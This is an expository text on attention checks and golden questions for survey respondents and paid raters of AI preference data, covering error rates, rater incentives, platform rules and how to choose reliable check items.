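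Sometimes people fail an attention check because the question is confusing. The polling company Morning Consult tried a question that told people to select one item from a list, then told them to ignore that instruction and select two particular items. More than half failed. Many of them picked one of the two required items, so they had apparently read at least part of the second instruction and got confused. The question was clear to the people who wrote it, but a trial run with a few careful readers would probably have exposed the problem.

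### One failure and two failures

How much should a single failure count against someone? The answer depends on how many people are careless to begin with, which is easy to forget. Take some invented rates. Suppose that 10 percent of people are careless, that 60 percent of careless people fail a certain check, and that 5 percent of attentive people fail it too. The share of attentive people among those who fail is

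$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.05}{0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.60} = \frac{0.045}{0.105} \approx 43\%$$

In a group of 1,000 people, 60 of the 100 careless people fail the check, as do 45 of the 900 attentive people. Although 95 percent of attentive people pass, 43 percent of the failures (45 of 105) are false alarms, because attentive people far outnumber careless ones.

Suppose everyone also takes a second check with the same error rates, and errors on the two checks are independent. A careless person then has a 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, chance of failing both, and an attentive person has a 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, chance. If only people who fail both are flagged, about 2 attentive people and 36 careless ones are flagged, so the share of false alarms drops to about 6 percent. But this rule misses 64 careless people. The table compares several rules using the same invented rates.

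| Rule for marking someone as careless | Careless people caught, out of 100 | Attentive people marked, out of 900 | Share of those marked who were attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a single check | 60 | 45 | 43% |
| Fails either of two checks | 84 | 88 | 51% |
| Fails both of two checks | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Fails at least two of three checks | 65 | 7 | 9% |

The last rule catches slightly more careless people than the single check and wrongly marks about a seventh as many attentive ones. Adding checks while still marking people as careless for failing any one of them wrongly marks more attentive people, since each new check gives them another chance to slip.

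The share of careless people is uncertain. Curran's review gives a best guess of around 10 percent, and Bowling and colleagues cite a range of 5 to 15 percent for notable carelessness, with many more people careless for part of a survey. If 5 percent of people were careless, 61 percent of failures on the single check in the example would be false alarms. If 15 percent were careless, 32 percent would be. A single failure is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness in a group with fewer careless raters.

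All of this assumes that errors are independent, and deliberate refusal can badly violate that assumption. If the overall rates stay the same but 3 percent of attentive people refuse every check on principle, while the remaining false alarms are independent slips, the refusers will fail both checks. About 27 attentive people then fail both, along with the same 36 careless ones, so false alarms make up 43 percent of those who fail both checks, the same share as with one check.

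### What three imperfect checks can show

Nobody knows these error rates in real data, because nobody can see who was attentive. Nakamura and Imai prove that three checks are still enough to work out what share of people were attentive, provided that the checks err independently and that attentive people pass each check more often than inattentive people do. Independence here means that, among people who are equally attentive and have the same measured background characteristics, passing one check doesn't change the chance of passing another.

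Three unreliable checks can be used together to estimate how unreliable each one is, partly because the data supply as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Three pass-or-fail checks produce eight possible patterns of results. The shares of people with each pattern add up to 100 percent, so only seven of the shares are independent. The seven unknowns are the share of attentive people and, for each check, the pass rates among attentive and inattentive people. With only two checks, the data supply three independent numbers for five unknowns, so many different answers fit equally well.

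The information comes from how often the checks agree. If errors are independent, two checks can agree more often than chance only because both depend on attention. Write q for the share of attentive people, and d₁ and d₂ for the gaps between the pass rates of attentive and inattentive people on the two checks. The covariance, a measure of how far two results move together, is then

$$\text{Cov}(C_1, C_2) = q(1-q)\,d_1 d_2$$

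Three checks give three such equations, one for each pair. A researcher can then use the share of people who pass all three checks to separate q from the gaps. In the invented example, where q is 0.9 and each gap is 0.55, the formula implies a correlation of only 0.29 between any two checks. Modest correlations like those in the Berinsky study therefore don't prove that the checks are poor.

Nakamura and Imai apply the method to a 2018 experiment by Andrew Guess and others, in which 2,454 people read ten tips for spotting false news and then answered three comprehension questions. About 82 percent got any given question right at the first attempt, but only 65.6 percent got all three right. The original analysis counted only this group as having taken in the tips. Nakamura and Imai estimate that 83.6 percent had done so, which would mean that requiring three correct answers misjudged many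 people who had understood the advice.

A rough calculation, assuming the three questions are equally good, gives a pass rate on each question of about 92 percent for people who took in the tips and about 33 percent for those who didn't. At that rate, someone who took in the tips would get all three right only 78 percent of the time. On the same assumption, there was a roughly four in five chance that a person who got exactly one question wrong had taken in the tips. For a person who got two wrong, the chance was about one in six.

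Nakamura and Imai also reanalysed the study with the four IMCs, which tested how people's views on a planned Ku Klux Klan rally changed when a news article presented it as a matter of public safety instead of free speech. The safety version reduced support for allowing the rally by 36 percentage points in the whole sample, and by 40 points among people who passed all four checks. They estimate that the effect among truly attentive people was 48 points, though the margins of error overlap. This estimate also assumes that the article had no average effect on inattentive people. Lundmark and colleagues found weaker effects among people who failed, but this does not necessarily contradict the assumption, because many of those people may have been attentive.

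### Why similar checks fail together

The independence condition is the method's weak point, and checks of the same kind are the most likely to violate it. Three IMCs share one trick, so a person who has seen it before may pass all three without reading much else, and a person who finds it insulting may ignore all three. Three bogus items may all confuse someone who isn't fluent in the language. Answers to three questions about one passage all depend on whether the person found it interesting. Nakamura and Imai give the example of a shared comprehension process that affects more than one check.

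Both of their applications are open to this objection. One uses several IMCs, and the other uses three questions about the same list of tips. They adjust for traits such as age and gender, and in the second application also for education and race, which removes some of the shared causes. They also offer a statistical test, but it assumes independence and examines only whether the checks distinguish attentive people from inattentive ones. Three checks give exactly as many numbers as there are unknowns, so the data can't be used to test independence itself. A fourth check would help because it gives 15 numbers for nine unknowns.

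If attentive people refuse every check, the method will probably count them as inattentive, because their results match those of people who never read anything. Mixing check designs makes this less likely, since someone who resents instructed response items may still answer a comprehension question, and someone who takes bogus items too literally can usually follow a plain instruction.

### Using several checks as a scale

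The usual advice now is to use several checks and add up the results. Bowling and colleagues recommend spreading multiple items evenly through a questionnaire and counting the failures. *Attention checks and how to use them* (2023), a review of the research, also advises using more than one check, especially in long surveys, but warns against long IMCs. It prefers checks that people can't easily identify, partly because these provoke less refusal. The Psychonomic Society's *Out-thinking sub-optimal survey responders* describes an open collection of more than 660 bogus items and similar statements. Borrowing tested items seems wise, given what Curran and Hauser found about improvised ones.

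Kane and colleagues ran four published experiments on 5,644 people, each after a mock vignette with three questions. The average effect was 0.28 standard deviations among people who got no question right, and it grew with each right answer, reaching 0.76 among people who got all three. Scoring attention on a scale revealed this gradual change, which a single pass mark would have hidden by sorting everyone into two groups. Each person went through the procedure twice with different vignettes, and the two scores correlated at 0.60. This is higher than the correlations between the single IMCs in the Berinsky study, as expected when slips on individual questions partly cancel out.

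In a separate study with 9,000 people, Kane and colleagues compared mock vignettes with a scale made of IMCs. The mock vignettes were slightly better at predicting how long people spent on the experiment and whether they could answer factual questions about it. This fits what Lundmark and colleagues found, since in both cases the better check tested the kind of reading the study required.

Reading time provides a different kind of evidence, and it can be measured without people knowing. Bowling and colleagues describe a common rule that flags anyone who spends less than two seconds per item on a page. Very fast answers are a good sign of inattention, but Rettig and Blom (2024) note that researchers have struggled to find a cutoff that separates attentive people from inattentive ones. Curran's review suggests applying several methods in sequence, each aimed at the kind of carelessness it detects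 best. Each method then needs a lenient cutoff, or the false alarms will add up as they did under the "fails either" rule.

Removing people who fail attention checks also changes the mix of respondents. In the studies by Kane and colleagues, non-white respondents generally scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower on the mock vignettes than white respondents, and younger people usually scored lower than older ones, while education made no consistent difference. The overall correlations were modest, and in one sample the average age rose only from 46 to 49 when the sample was limited to people who passed. A company that wants its reward model to reflect the preferences of a broad population should still compare its raters before and after it removes anyone, because a strict pass mark could tilt the data toward some groups even when every check works as intended.

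## What changes when passing the check is worth money

Someone who fails an attention check in an academic survey often loses only their place in the analysis. A rater who fails one may lose a bonus, the pay for a whole batch of work, or the job. This gives raters a financial reason to read whatever the buyer might be checking, but not the rest.

### The argument

The case against checks that raters can recognise rests on three premises:

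1. The rater's pay or future work depends on the checks.
2. The rater can tell the checks from the ordinary items.
3. Careful reading takes effort, and the rater can decide item by item whether to make it.

If all three assumptions hold, a rater who cares only about money will read the checks and rush through everything else. The rater will pass, and the buyer will learn almost nothing about the quality of the ordinary labels. This also assumes that the rater has no other reason to care about the ordinary items, such as pride in the work or a supervisor who rereads some of it.

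Suppose a batch of 100 comparisons includes ten golden questions, judging a comparison carefully takes a minute, and a five-second glance is enough to spot a golden question. A rater who judges every comparison carefully needs 100 minutes, while one who glances at all 100 and carefully judges only the golden questions needs about 18. If the batch pays $25, the first rater earns $15 an hour and the second about $82.

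More generally, let a batch have n items, of which k are checks, and let careful judgement take time c and a glance take time g. Being selective saves time whenever

$$ng + kc < nc, \quad \text{or} \quad g < c\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

In the example, the trick is worthwhile as long as the rater can spot a golden question in less than 54 seconds. A rater who must read both responses to tell whether an item is golden has already done most of the work of judging it.

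The coin-flip model shows how far recognition distorts the buyer's estimate. Suppose a rater recognises a share r of the golden questions and gets all of those right. The rater treats the rest like ordinary items, judging a share η of them carefully and guessing on the others. A buyer who doesn't know about the recognition will estimate the commitment level as

$$\hat{\eta} = \eta + r(1-\eta)$$

| True commitment level on ordinary items | Estimate if the rater recognises no golden questions | Half of them | All of them |
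|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

The estimate is furthest off for the raters who read least, whom the buyer most wants to find. Adding more golden questions makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce this bias.

Pay clearly depends on checks in some places. Researchers and AI developers who recruit paid participants through the company Prolific can refuse to pay those who fail attention checks. Prolific warns in *Who should I reject?* that it removes participants who collect too many rejections. It also keeps a quality score for each participant, which changes with researchers' approvals, according to its *Methodological justification pack*. The other two premises are harder to establish.

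### Do paid workers spot the checks?

In early evidence, experienced online workers did not pass checks more often than students, as they should if money and practice teach people to spot them. *Data Collection in a Flat World* (Goodman, Cryder and Cheema, 2013) reports two studies of workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for short online tasks. In one, the workers passed an IMC less often than students who took part under supervision. In the other, they did about as well as a well-paid, supervised sample from the general community. MTurk workers were also more likely to look up answers on the internet, even when a right answer earned them nothing, which is odd for people who are only saving effort.

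In three online studies, David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz (2016) found that MTurk workers passed instructional manipulation checks more often than college students. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior exposure to instructional manipulation checks does not attenuate survey context effects*, put the usual pass rate on MTurk above 90 percent. They attribute this to the fact that workers' pay depends on performance and their future work depends on employers' ratings.

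The two comparisons conflict less than they seem to. Goodman and colleagues compared the workers with supervised students, whereas Hauser and Schwarz's students took part online. In the first IMC study, by Oppenheimer and colleagues, supervised students failed about half as often as a similar unsupervised group. Part of the reversal may therefore come from the difference between the student groups, rather than from anything MTurk workers had learned in the meantime.

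Hauser and Schwarz also tested more directly whether practice explained the workers' better performance. Two of their three studies used IMCs that the workers were unlikely to have seen before, and the workers still did better than the students, so they can't have been relying only on memory of the well-known questions. They might have learned something more general, for example that a long paragraph above an easy question usually hides an instruction, or they might read more carefully. The workers also reacted more strongly than the students to a tiny change in the wording of a task. This suggests that careful reading is at least part of the explanation, because a habit of looking for traps wouldn't obviously produce that reaction.

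Pass rates also vary with where online workers are recruited and with their reputations. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* compares five sources of participants and found that people on Prolific and on CloudResearch, another recruitment service, passed various checks more often than MTurk workers, students or people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics. The Psychonomic Society's *High quality MTurk data* describes research in which only 66 percent of MTurk workers with low reputations passed. The failures of the other third show that not everyone with money at stake can spot a check at a glance. Prolific, which competes with MTurk for customers, has suggested that experienced MTurk workers may know how to pass without reading everything thoroughly.

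Pass rates can't show whether a worker reads everything or only the checks, because both kinds of worker pass. The design of the checks is better evidence. Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, point out that the right answer to a check must be very explicit, or a wrong answer could mean something other than inattention. But anyone who reads an item as explicit as "please select four" also knows that it is a check.

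Prolific requires any attention check that gives an instruction to be this explicit. According to its *Why do you need checks in your study?*, a researcher may refuse payment over such a check only if it states plainly what to do, is easy to read and doesn't depend on memory. Prolific also tells participants, in its *Submission guidelines*, to "stay alert for attention checks".

Prolific notes in *Failed attention checks* that when a check looks much like the many questions around it, people understandably skip the text and fail. They may well be answering the real questions properly, especially if those questions don't depend on the instructions. A buyer who makes an instructed response item harder to spot therefore gets more false alarms, though making it easier to spot means a pass is weaker evidence of attention.

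### Do they neglect everything else?

Recognising a check does no harm if the rater reads the other items anyway. Checco, Bates and Demartini found in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who received hints about which items were golden spent more time on those items but did not neglect the others, so overall quality improved. This counts against the most extreme version of the argument, that everyone who can cut corners does. The finding doesn't show what would happen with higher stakes, duller work or raters who have had months to learn what they can get away with.

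Other evidence suggests that passing a check guarantees little even when nobody is being strategic. *Are You For Real* (2023), a survey experiment presented by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, compares four attention checks with a control group that had none. Between 1 and 5 percent of respondents failed, depending on the check. Of those who failed, 45 to 100 percent also failed at least one other test of quality, such as giving a sensible answer to an open question. Of those who passed, 16 to 22 percent failed at least one other test, little better than the 22 percent in the control group.

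The most effective check identified about 22 of the roughly 122 people in its group who failed some other test, or 18 percent. The other three identified between 5 and 8 percent. Failing a check was a sign of poor answers, but most people who gave poor answers passed, possibly because the checks were too easy.

The experiments by Hauser and colleagues offer a closer look at people who pass. They gave 798 MTurk workers a survey containing an IMC and several questions known to bring out satisficing, and analysed only the 93 percent or so who passed. These people had read a long paragraph and followed its hidden instruction. They still took many of the usual shortcuts:

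- When "the government" was the first answer to a question about who should provide housing, 49 percent chose it. When it was the last, 36 percent did.
- Workers who had to tick every Amazon department they had bought from ticked 3.7 on average. Workers who had to say yes or no to each department reported 4.7.
- Asked to rate 13 reality television shows, they gave the same rating to 8.5 of them on average when the question came third in the survey, and to 9.4 when it came sixth.

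*It's a Trap!* (Sunderrajan, 2014), a student thesis on the same survey, adds that 13 percent of those who passed gave all 13 shows the same rating. Some of them may really feel the same about every reality show, but that wouldn't explain why identical ratings became more common later in the survey. These findings show that people can pass a demanding check and satisfice on ordinary questions a minute or two apart, though they don't prove that the workers saved their attention for the IMC.

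In some recent MTurk samples, people who agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite, and removing those who failed common attention checks did not solve the problem.

Some evidence suggests, however, that workers who pass attention checks are not just good at spotting them. CloudResearch has assessed about 165,000 MTurk workers and sorted them into an approved group and a blocked group. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* compares 900 people from these two groups and from MTurk's standard pool. The approved workers passed more attention checks, and they also understood more of what they read, contradicted themselves less and left the survey window less often. But these are differences between groups, and a buyer usually has to decide about one person.

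On the evidence as a whole, many online workers read more than the checks require. But a buyer can't tell them from workers who read only the checks, because both groups pass checks they can recognise.

### What checks do to people who are already careful

An attention check can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Kung and colleagues note that this mostly affects careful people, because careless people don't notice the check. Careful people are also the ones whose answers the researcher keeps.

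Hauser and Schwarz showed the effect in two experiments published in 2015. In the first, participants took an IMC and the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. For example, if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? The answer is five minutes, but many people say 100. The half of participants who took the IMC first scored higher than the half who took it last. *Online survey researchers should be cautious with trick questions* (Wadley, 2015) also describes the second experiment, in which taking the IMC first led to more correct answers on a test of biased reasoning. Hauser's explanation is that people think harder to avoid being tricked again.

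Suspicion doesn't always help. Sunderrajan describes a study in which Hauser and Schwarz gave people an IMC along with two other questions. One was the "Moses illusion", a trick question that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, when the ark was Noah's. The other was a plain question whose obvious answer, Switzerland, was right. People who had seen the IMC made fewer mistakes on the trick question but more on the plain one. The study is unpublished, so it deserves only modest weight.

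These effects don't seem to extend to ordinary survey questions. Kung and colleagues gave 451 MTurk workers a 24-item questionnaire about helpfulness and conscientiousness at work, with or without two instructed response items mixed in. On a seven-point scale, the averages were 5.64 with the checks and 5.54 without, a difference small enough to be chance. In a second study, which used an IMC, the averages were 5.33 with it and 5.29 without. Kung and colleagues also tested whether the checks changed how people understood the questions, and found no sign that they did.

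Hauser and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from 12 small experiments spread over two surveys. Each experiment placed the IMC either before or after questions whose answers depend on details of their design, such as the order of the options. Taking the IMC first made a difference only for a question about how important television was to people. The statistical evidence for that difference was marginal, and one such result in 12 could easily be luck.

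To explain why an IMC would improve reasoning but not reduce satisficing, Hauser and colleagues suggest that it puts people on guard only when a later question also looks tricky and has an answer they can check. They had not tested this. If it is right, an IMC might help raters who are looking for a false claim in a fluent response, but not those choosing between two birthday poems.

Pollsters would rather avoid this extra care, because they want to know how people think when nobody has put them on guard. A sample that reasons better than the population gives a wrong estimate of it. A company paying for safety labels, however, wants each rater's best judgement, so it benefits if a trick question at the start makes raters look harder for errors. But if the company wants to know which response ordinary users would like at first sight, raters who are looking for traps may give it the wrong answer,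 as some did about Switzerland.

### Who loses the money

Prolific's help pages give unusually detailed public rules on when participants may lose pay for failing a check. Prolific uses the term IMC mostly for what survey researchers call an instructed response item, since it requires the question itself to name the answer. A classic IMC, with its buried instruction, probably doesn't qualify. The rules also allow bogus items if they need no prior knowledge, offer no neutral option and have no wrong answer that a participant could justify.

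| What happened | May the researcher refuse to pay? |
|---|---|
| Failed one attention check in a study shorter than five minutes | Yes |
| Failed one attention check in a longer study | No |
| Failed two or more attention checks in a longer study | Yes |
| Finished exceptionally fast, at least three standard deviations below the average time | Yes |
| Failed a comprehension check twice | No, but the researcher asks them to withdraw |
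| Scored below the researcher's own accuracy threshold | No |

Golden questions seem to fall under the last row. A researcher may exclude the data of someone who gets too many wrong, but must still pay for the work. This rule is sensible, since a wrong answer to a hard comparison may reflect a lack of knowledge. It also means a buyer who wants golden questions to affect pay would probably have to attach a bonus to them, as Liu, Cai and colleagues did.

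Prolific is less consistent when it addresses AI companies. For labelling tasks, its *AI Task Builder FAQs* gives exceptional speed and obvious lack of effort as grounds for rejection, in line with the general rules. But a page for AI customers lists failed comprehension checks as a reason to reject a submission, although Prolific's own policy forbids rejecting submissions for that reason.

Raters lose wages when a check wrongly flags them as careless. In the previous section's invented example, an attentive person had a 5 percent chance of failing any one check. Someone who completed 200 short studies a year, each with a single check, would lose their pay for about ten of them. If each study instead had two checks and rejected only people who failed both, and slips were independent, they would lose pay for about one study every two years. Each rejection also counts against the person's record.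 Participants can message the researcher, dispute the decision or ask for mediation, as Prolific's *Why was my submission rejected?* explains, but this takes unpaid time.

When careless people can recognise a check, a larger share of those who lose their pay lose it unfairly. In the same example, 43 percent of the people who failed a single check were attentive. If half of the careless people learn to spot the check and always pass it, failures by careless people drop from 60 to 30 per 1,000 people. Failures by attentive people stay at 45, so attentive people make up 60 percent of those who lose their pay. Money may also make attentive people slip less often, which would lower that share.

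Honest raters also have a reason to look out for checks, because they could be wrongly flagged as careless. So if raters discuss checks, or slow down when they see one, that doesn't show they are cheating on the rest of the work.

### Consequences for each design

Tying pay to passing weakens instructed response items more than other checks, because a rater can find them by scanning for a word like "select", which takes far less time than judging a comparison. A pass then shows little more than that the rater was present and could read. These items may still be worth including to catch scripts and raters who don't look at the task at all, and their plain wording makes failing them one of the fairer grounds for refusing pay.

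IMCs take longer to read, but they are easy to recognize because a long paragraph above a trivial question stands out in a batch of comparisons. Raters need to learn this pattern only once. In paid rating work, IMCs may be most useful at the start, as a warning that the details matter, with no pay depending on the result.

Bogus items, such as "I have never brushed my teeth", require a little more thought than explicit instructions because they don't name their answer. They can pass for ordinary statements at first glance in a questionnaire, but among pairs of AI responses they are as conspicuous as an instruction. The equivalent in rating work is a comparison in which one response is absurd, which raters can recognise from its first line.

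Raters gain less from recognizing a comprehension question, because they have to read the material to answer it. They can still read only the text the question covers, or search that text for the answer. Comprehension questions work better when they come without warning after an ordinary item, so that any item might be followed by one. That conflicts with Prolific's rule that comprehension checks come at the start and let people reread the text.

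Nothing in a repeated item marks it as a check. A rater can recognise it only by remembering the earlier item, which is hard for someone who never read it. But a rater can pass without recognising the repeat by following a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer response.

Money tied to golden questions gives raters a reason to read every item only if those questions look like ordinary work. If telling a golden comparison from a real one takes almost as long as judging it, raters save little time by being selective. A golden question with an instruction pasted into the prompt is easy to spot, so it lacks this advantage. Liu, Cai and colleagues compared the two kinds in an experiment with paid raters. Raters can also learn to spot golden questions that look ordinary at first. With visible gold, they find out after each golden question whether they were right, and so learn what such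 questions look like. They also come to recognise any golden question they have seen often enough.

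## What makes a good golden question

Golden questions come from crowdsourcing, in which a company splits a large job into small tasks and gives them to many workers online. Around 2010, the companies selling this work needed a cheap way to check the work of thousands of strangers, and they had most of the problems that requesters of AI training data have now.

### The mix of answers

Researchers learned early that it matters how often each answer is the right one. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) had MTurk workers judge whether products returned by a shop's search engine matched the shopper's query. For the query "iphone", the right label was "Matching" for an iPhone and "Not Matching" for an iPhone case. Two rarer labels covered spam and unrelated products.

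Workers first had to get through 20 golden questions, then saw five more for every 20 ordinary items. These were visible gold, so a worker who made a mistake saw the right answer and the reason for it. Workers who kept making mistakes were warned and then blocked.

Le and colleagues randomly split 255 workers among five sets of golden questions with different mixes of correct answers. The correct answer to about 83 percent of the ordinary items was "Not Matching".

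| Golden questions whose answer was "Not Matching" | Average accuracy of a worker on ordinary items | How often a worker's "Not Matching" was right |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 90.9% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 89.5% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 91.5% |

Workers were most accurate when the golden questions had nearly the same mix of answers as the real work. That may not be a good reason to copy the real mix, because a person who clicked "Not Matching" every time would have scored 83 percent on the real work, better than the average worker in any group. The same person would have got 84 percent of the golden questions right in the set closest to the real mix, but only 47 percent in the most even set.

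Five workers judged each ordinary item, and the majority decided its label. These labels were most accurate with the most even set, at 87.7 percent, compared with 85 percent for the set that copied the real mix. Le and colleagues think workers quickly notice that one answer dominates, start to expect it and miss the exceptions. A majority vote can't correct a bias like this if most of the workers share it, though it can correct scattered mistakes.

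The experiment was small, with only 17 to 37 workers per set passing the initial training. The percentages imply about 600 ordinary items, so the gap between 87.7 and 85 percent is about 16 items. Workers may also have remembered earlier runs of the task, in which about 80 percent of the answers were "Matching". The case against lopsided golden questions holds even without these results, because anyone who clicks the same button every time will pass them.

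### Making enough of them

Golden questions also become less effective with reuse. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research and points out that questions from a small pool come up repeatedly and workers flag them. To deal with this, Appen, a company that sells labelling work, by default limits how many items a person can do based on how many test questions the requester has made. At the rate Le and colleagues used, 100 golden questions would cover 400 ordinary items, or about one long day's work if each item takes a minute.

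Each golden question also needs a known right answer, and crowdsourcing exists largely because right answers are expensive. In 2011 David Oleson and others, including three of the researchers from the search experiment, proposed using a computer program to generate golden questions. People first audit earlier labels to decide what changes the program should make. The program then applies those changes to items whose answers are already known. For instance, it could take a search result that correctly shows an iPhone and replace the phone with a phone case, which changes the right answer from "Matching" to "Not Matching". According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, this method supplied more golden questions without raising costs.

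Another approach is to turn ordinary items into golden questions. Google's patent application *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes choosing items according to how workers answered them and how accurate those workers were. The system later drops golden questions that are old or too subjective. In *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2013) suggest adaptive exploration, in which a program uses the answers so far to decide where to collect more. They had tried it only in a simplified model.

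Le and colleagues note that workers may agree on an answer because it is right, but also because they share a cultural bias, read an ambiguous question the same way or cheat together. A golden question whose answer reflects a shared bias will penalize workers who don't have that bias.

Feedback makes the supply problem worse, because a requester who tells workers which questions were golden needs to replace those questions sooner. But it can also improve the work. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked MTurk workers to draw boxes around faces in photographs. They tried paying more for photographs with more faces, offering bonuses, splitting up the task, having workers improve each other's boxes, and visible gold, which means telling workers which questions were golden. Only visible gold improved the work, and a refined version with warnings and bonuses made the boxes 7.5 percent more accurate than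 having no visible gold.

The requirements that came out of this work are easy to state but hard to satisfy together.

| Requirement | Purpose | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Clear answers | Careful raters should pass | Many ordinary items are close calls, so a clear one stands out |
| Likeness to ordinary items | Raters shouldn't be able to pick out the checks | Ordinary work may have a lopsided mix of answers |
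| Balanced answers | Clicking the same button every time shouldn't work | The requester has to throw away good questions to even out the mix |
| Little repetition | Raters shouldn't pass from memory | A larger pool costs more |
| Low cost | The requester can afford enough questions | Cheap methods produce more wrong or doubtful answers |

### Why certainty and similarity matter

Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two of these requirements from a mathematical model. Golden questions should have highly certain answers and be similar in format to the ordinary items.

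Rearranging the coin-flip formula shows why certainty helps. When a share p of careful people favour one response, a rater picks it with probability

$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Full care raises this chance by p − ½ over guessing, and this gain falls to zero as opinion approaches an even split. The last column below compares how many questions a requester would need to estimate η with the same precision, for a rater whose true η is 0.5.

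| Careful people who favour the same response | Gain from full care | Questions needed, relative to a certain item |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 points | 1 |
| 90% | 40 points | 1.75 |
| 75% | 25 points | 5 |
| 60% | 10 points | 33 |
| 50% | None | No number is enough |

Uncertain items can also make a careful rater look careless, because the 60 percent describes a population and an individual may differ from it. Suppose a rater reads everything but often prefers the less popular answer, and agrees with the majority on only 40 percent of these items. Solving the formula for η gives −1, which is impossible, and a requester who relied on that score would rank this rater below someone flipping a coin. Liu and colleagues give examples of pairs with no certain answer, including two histories of the bed that both run from simple platforms to modern mattresses. Two careful readers could easily disagree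 about which is better.

Golden questions should be similar to the other questions because η is assumed to be the same on both. This assumption fails when raters recognise the checks, but also when they behave differently for innocent reasons. For example, a rater may read safety questions closely and skim long answers about tax law, so golden questions about safety would give too high an estimate for the tax questions.

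Liu and colleagues want golden questions to have the same distribution and format as the rest of the work. Taken literally, this conflicts with the need for golden questions to have certain answers, because the clearest items aren't typical of a dataset full of close calls. The sensible compromise is probably to match the ordinary items in subject, length and style, and let the golden questions differ only in how clear the answer is.

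### Choosing pairs with a reward model

Their selection method starts with unlabelled comparisons from the dataset that raters will work on, so the golden questions automatically have the right format.

1. An existing reward model gives each of the two responses a score.
2. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a probability p that people prefer the first response.
3. A program computes the certainty of the pair, c = 2|p − ½|. This is 0 when the model considers the responses equal and close to 1 when it is sure.
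4. The program sorts the pairs by certainty and keeps the top ones, from a few tens up to a hundred.
5. Human experts can then go through these candidates and discard any whose answer is doubtful.

A one-point gap between the two scores gives a certainty of 0.46, and a three-point gap gives 0.91. Certainty always rises with the gap, so the method amounts to keeping the pairs with the widest gaps.

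To test whether the model's certainty predicts its agreement with existing labels, Liu and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter reward model's predictions with the labels in six preference datasets. On the tenth of pairs where the model was most certain, its predictions matched the labels more than 90 percent of the time for most of the datasets. Agreement was lower on the most certain half and lowest across all pairs. Two smaller reward models showed the same pattern.

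Some of these tests were easier than they sound. Liu and colleagues left ties out of the dataset of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response in the safety dataset. The labels in another dataset, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4, so agreement there is between two AI systems.

Agreement of 90 percent isn't good enough for an answer key used to decide raters' pay. A disagreement may mean that the human label was wrong, but some of the model's answers will be wrong too. If 5 percent of the answers in the key were wrong, a rater who judged ten golden questions perfectly would have only about a 60 percent chance of a perfect score. The experts in the last step are therefore essential if raters can lose money.

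### The experiment with 90 raters

Liu and colleagues also tested their golden questions on people. They recruited 90 raters through Prolific and asked them to pick the safer response in nine comparisons, two of them golden. For 45 raters, the golden questions were the two most certain pairs in the safety dataset, presented like the other comparisons. The reward model gave each a probability above 0.9999. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. Each rater received £1, plus £0.50 if they got both golden questions right.

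| Type of golden question | Accuracy on ordinary items, raters who got both right | Accuracy on ordinary items, raters who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that real golden questions are better at separating good raters from bad ones. The difference between 11.1 and 7.0 points is in the direction their theory predicts, but with 90 raters it could easily be luck.

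How easily chance could produce the difference between the gaps depends on the sizes of the groups, which can be roughly worked out from the averages. The paper's appendix prints eight comparisons instead of nine, which leaves six ordinary ones. On six items, the averages for real golden questions fit 30 raters who passed and 15 who failed, or the reverse. Several splits fit the instructed questions, such as 31 and 14. If the splits were 30 and 15 for the real golden questions and 31 and 14 for the instructed ones, the standard error of the difference (how much it would typically vary between samples) is about 6.5 points. Other plausible splits give at least 6.

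The observed difference is 4.1 points, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about half the time. This calculation treats every click as independent, but some raters are better than others across all items, which makes chance an even more likely explanation. A study would need around 1,800 raters to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The 11.1-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so real golden questions probably predict the quality of other labels, but it is unclear whether they predict it better than instructed ones.

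The instructed questions were also a rather weak baseline for comparison. Liu and colleagues added the instruction to the prompt, where a rater might mistake it for part of the user's text, although it was labelled as an attention check. They also chose at random which response raters were told to select. One of their printed examples has a prompt asking how to use social media to make an ex feel bad, followed by an instruction to select the response that recommends hurtful comments. The task was to choose the safer response, so a careful rater could fail the check by doing that.

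The ordinary items were also unusually clear. Liu and colleagues kept only those where a reward model gave the dataset's preferred response a probability above 0.9, so that the label could serve as the right answer. Real work contains many items where the better response is less obvious, and the experiment doesn't show how well the golden questions predict performance on those. Some of the items they kept still look doubtful to a human reader. In one, a user asks how to shame a political opponent in a debate, and both responses offer advice on doing it.

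The experiment also does not show that golden questions make people work harder. All raters had read that their bonus depended on an attention check "which looks similar to the others", and there was no comparison group without a check or without a bonus. Golden and ordinary scores can correlate even when everyone reads carefully, if some people have a different idea of what "safer" means.

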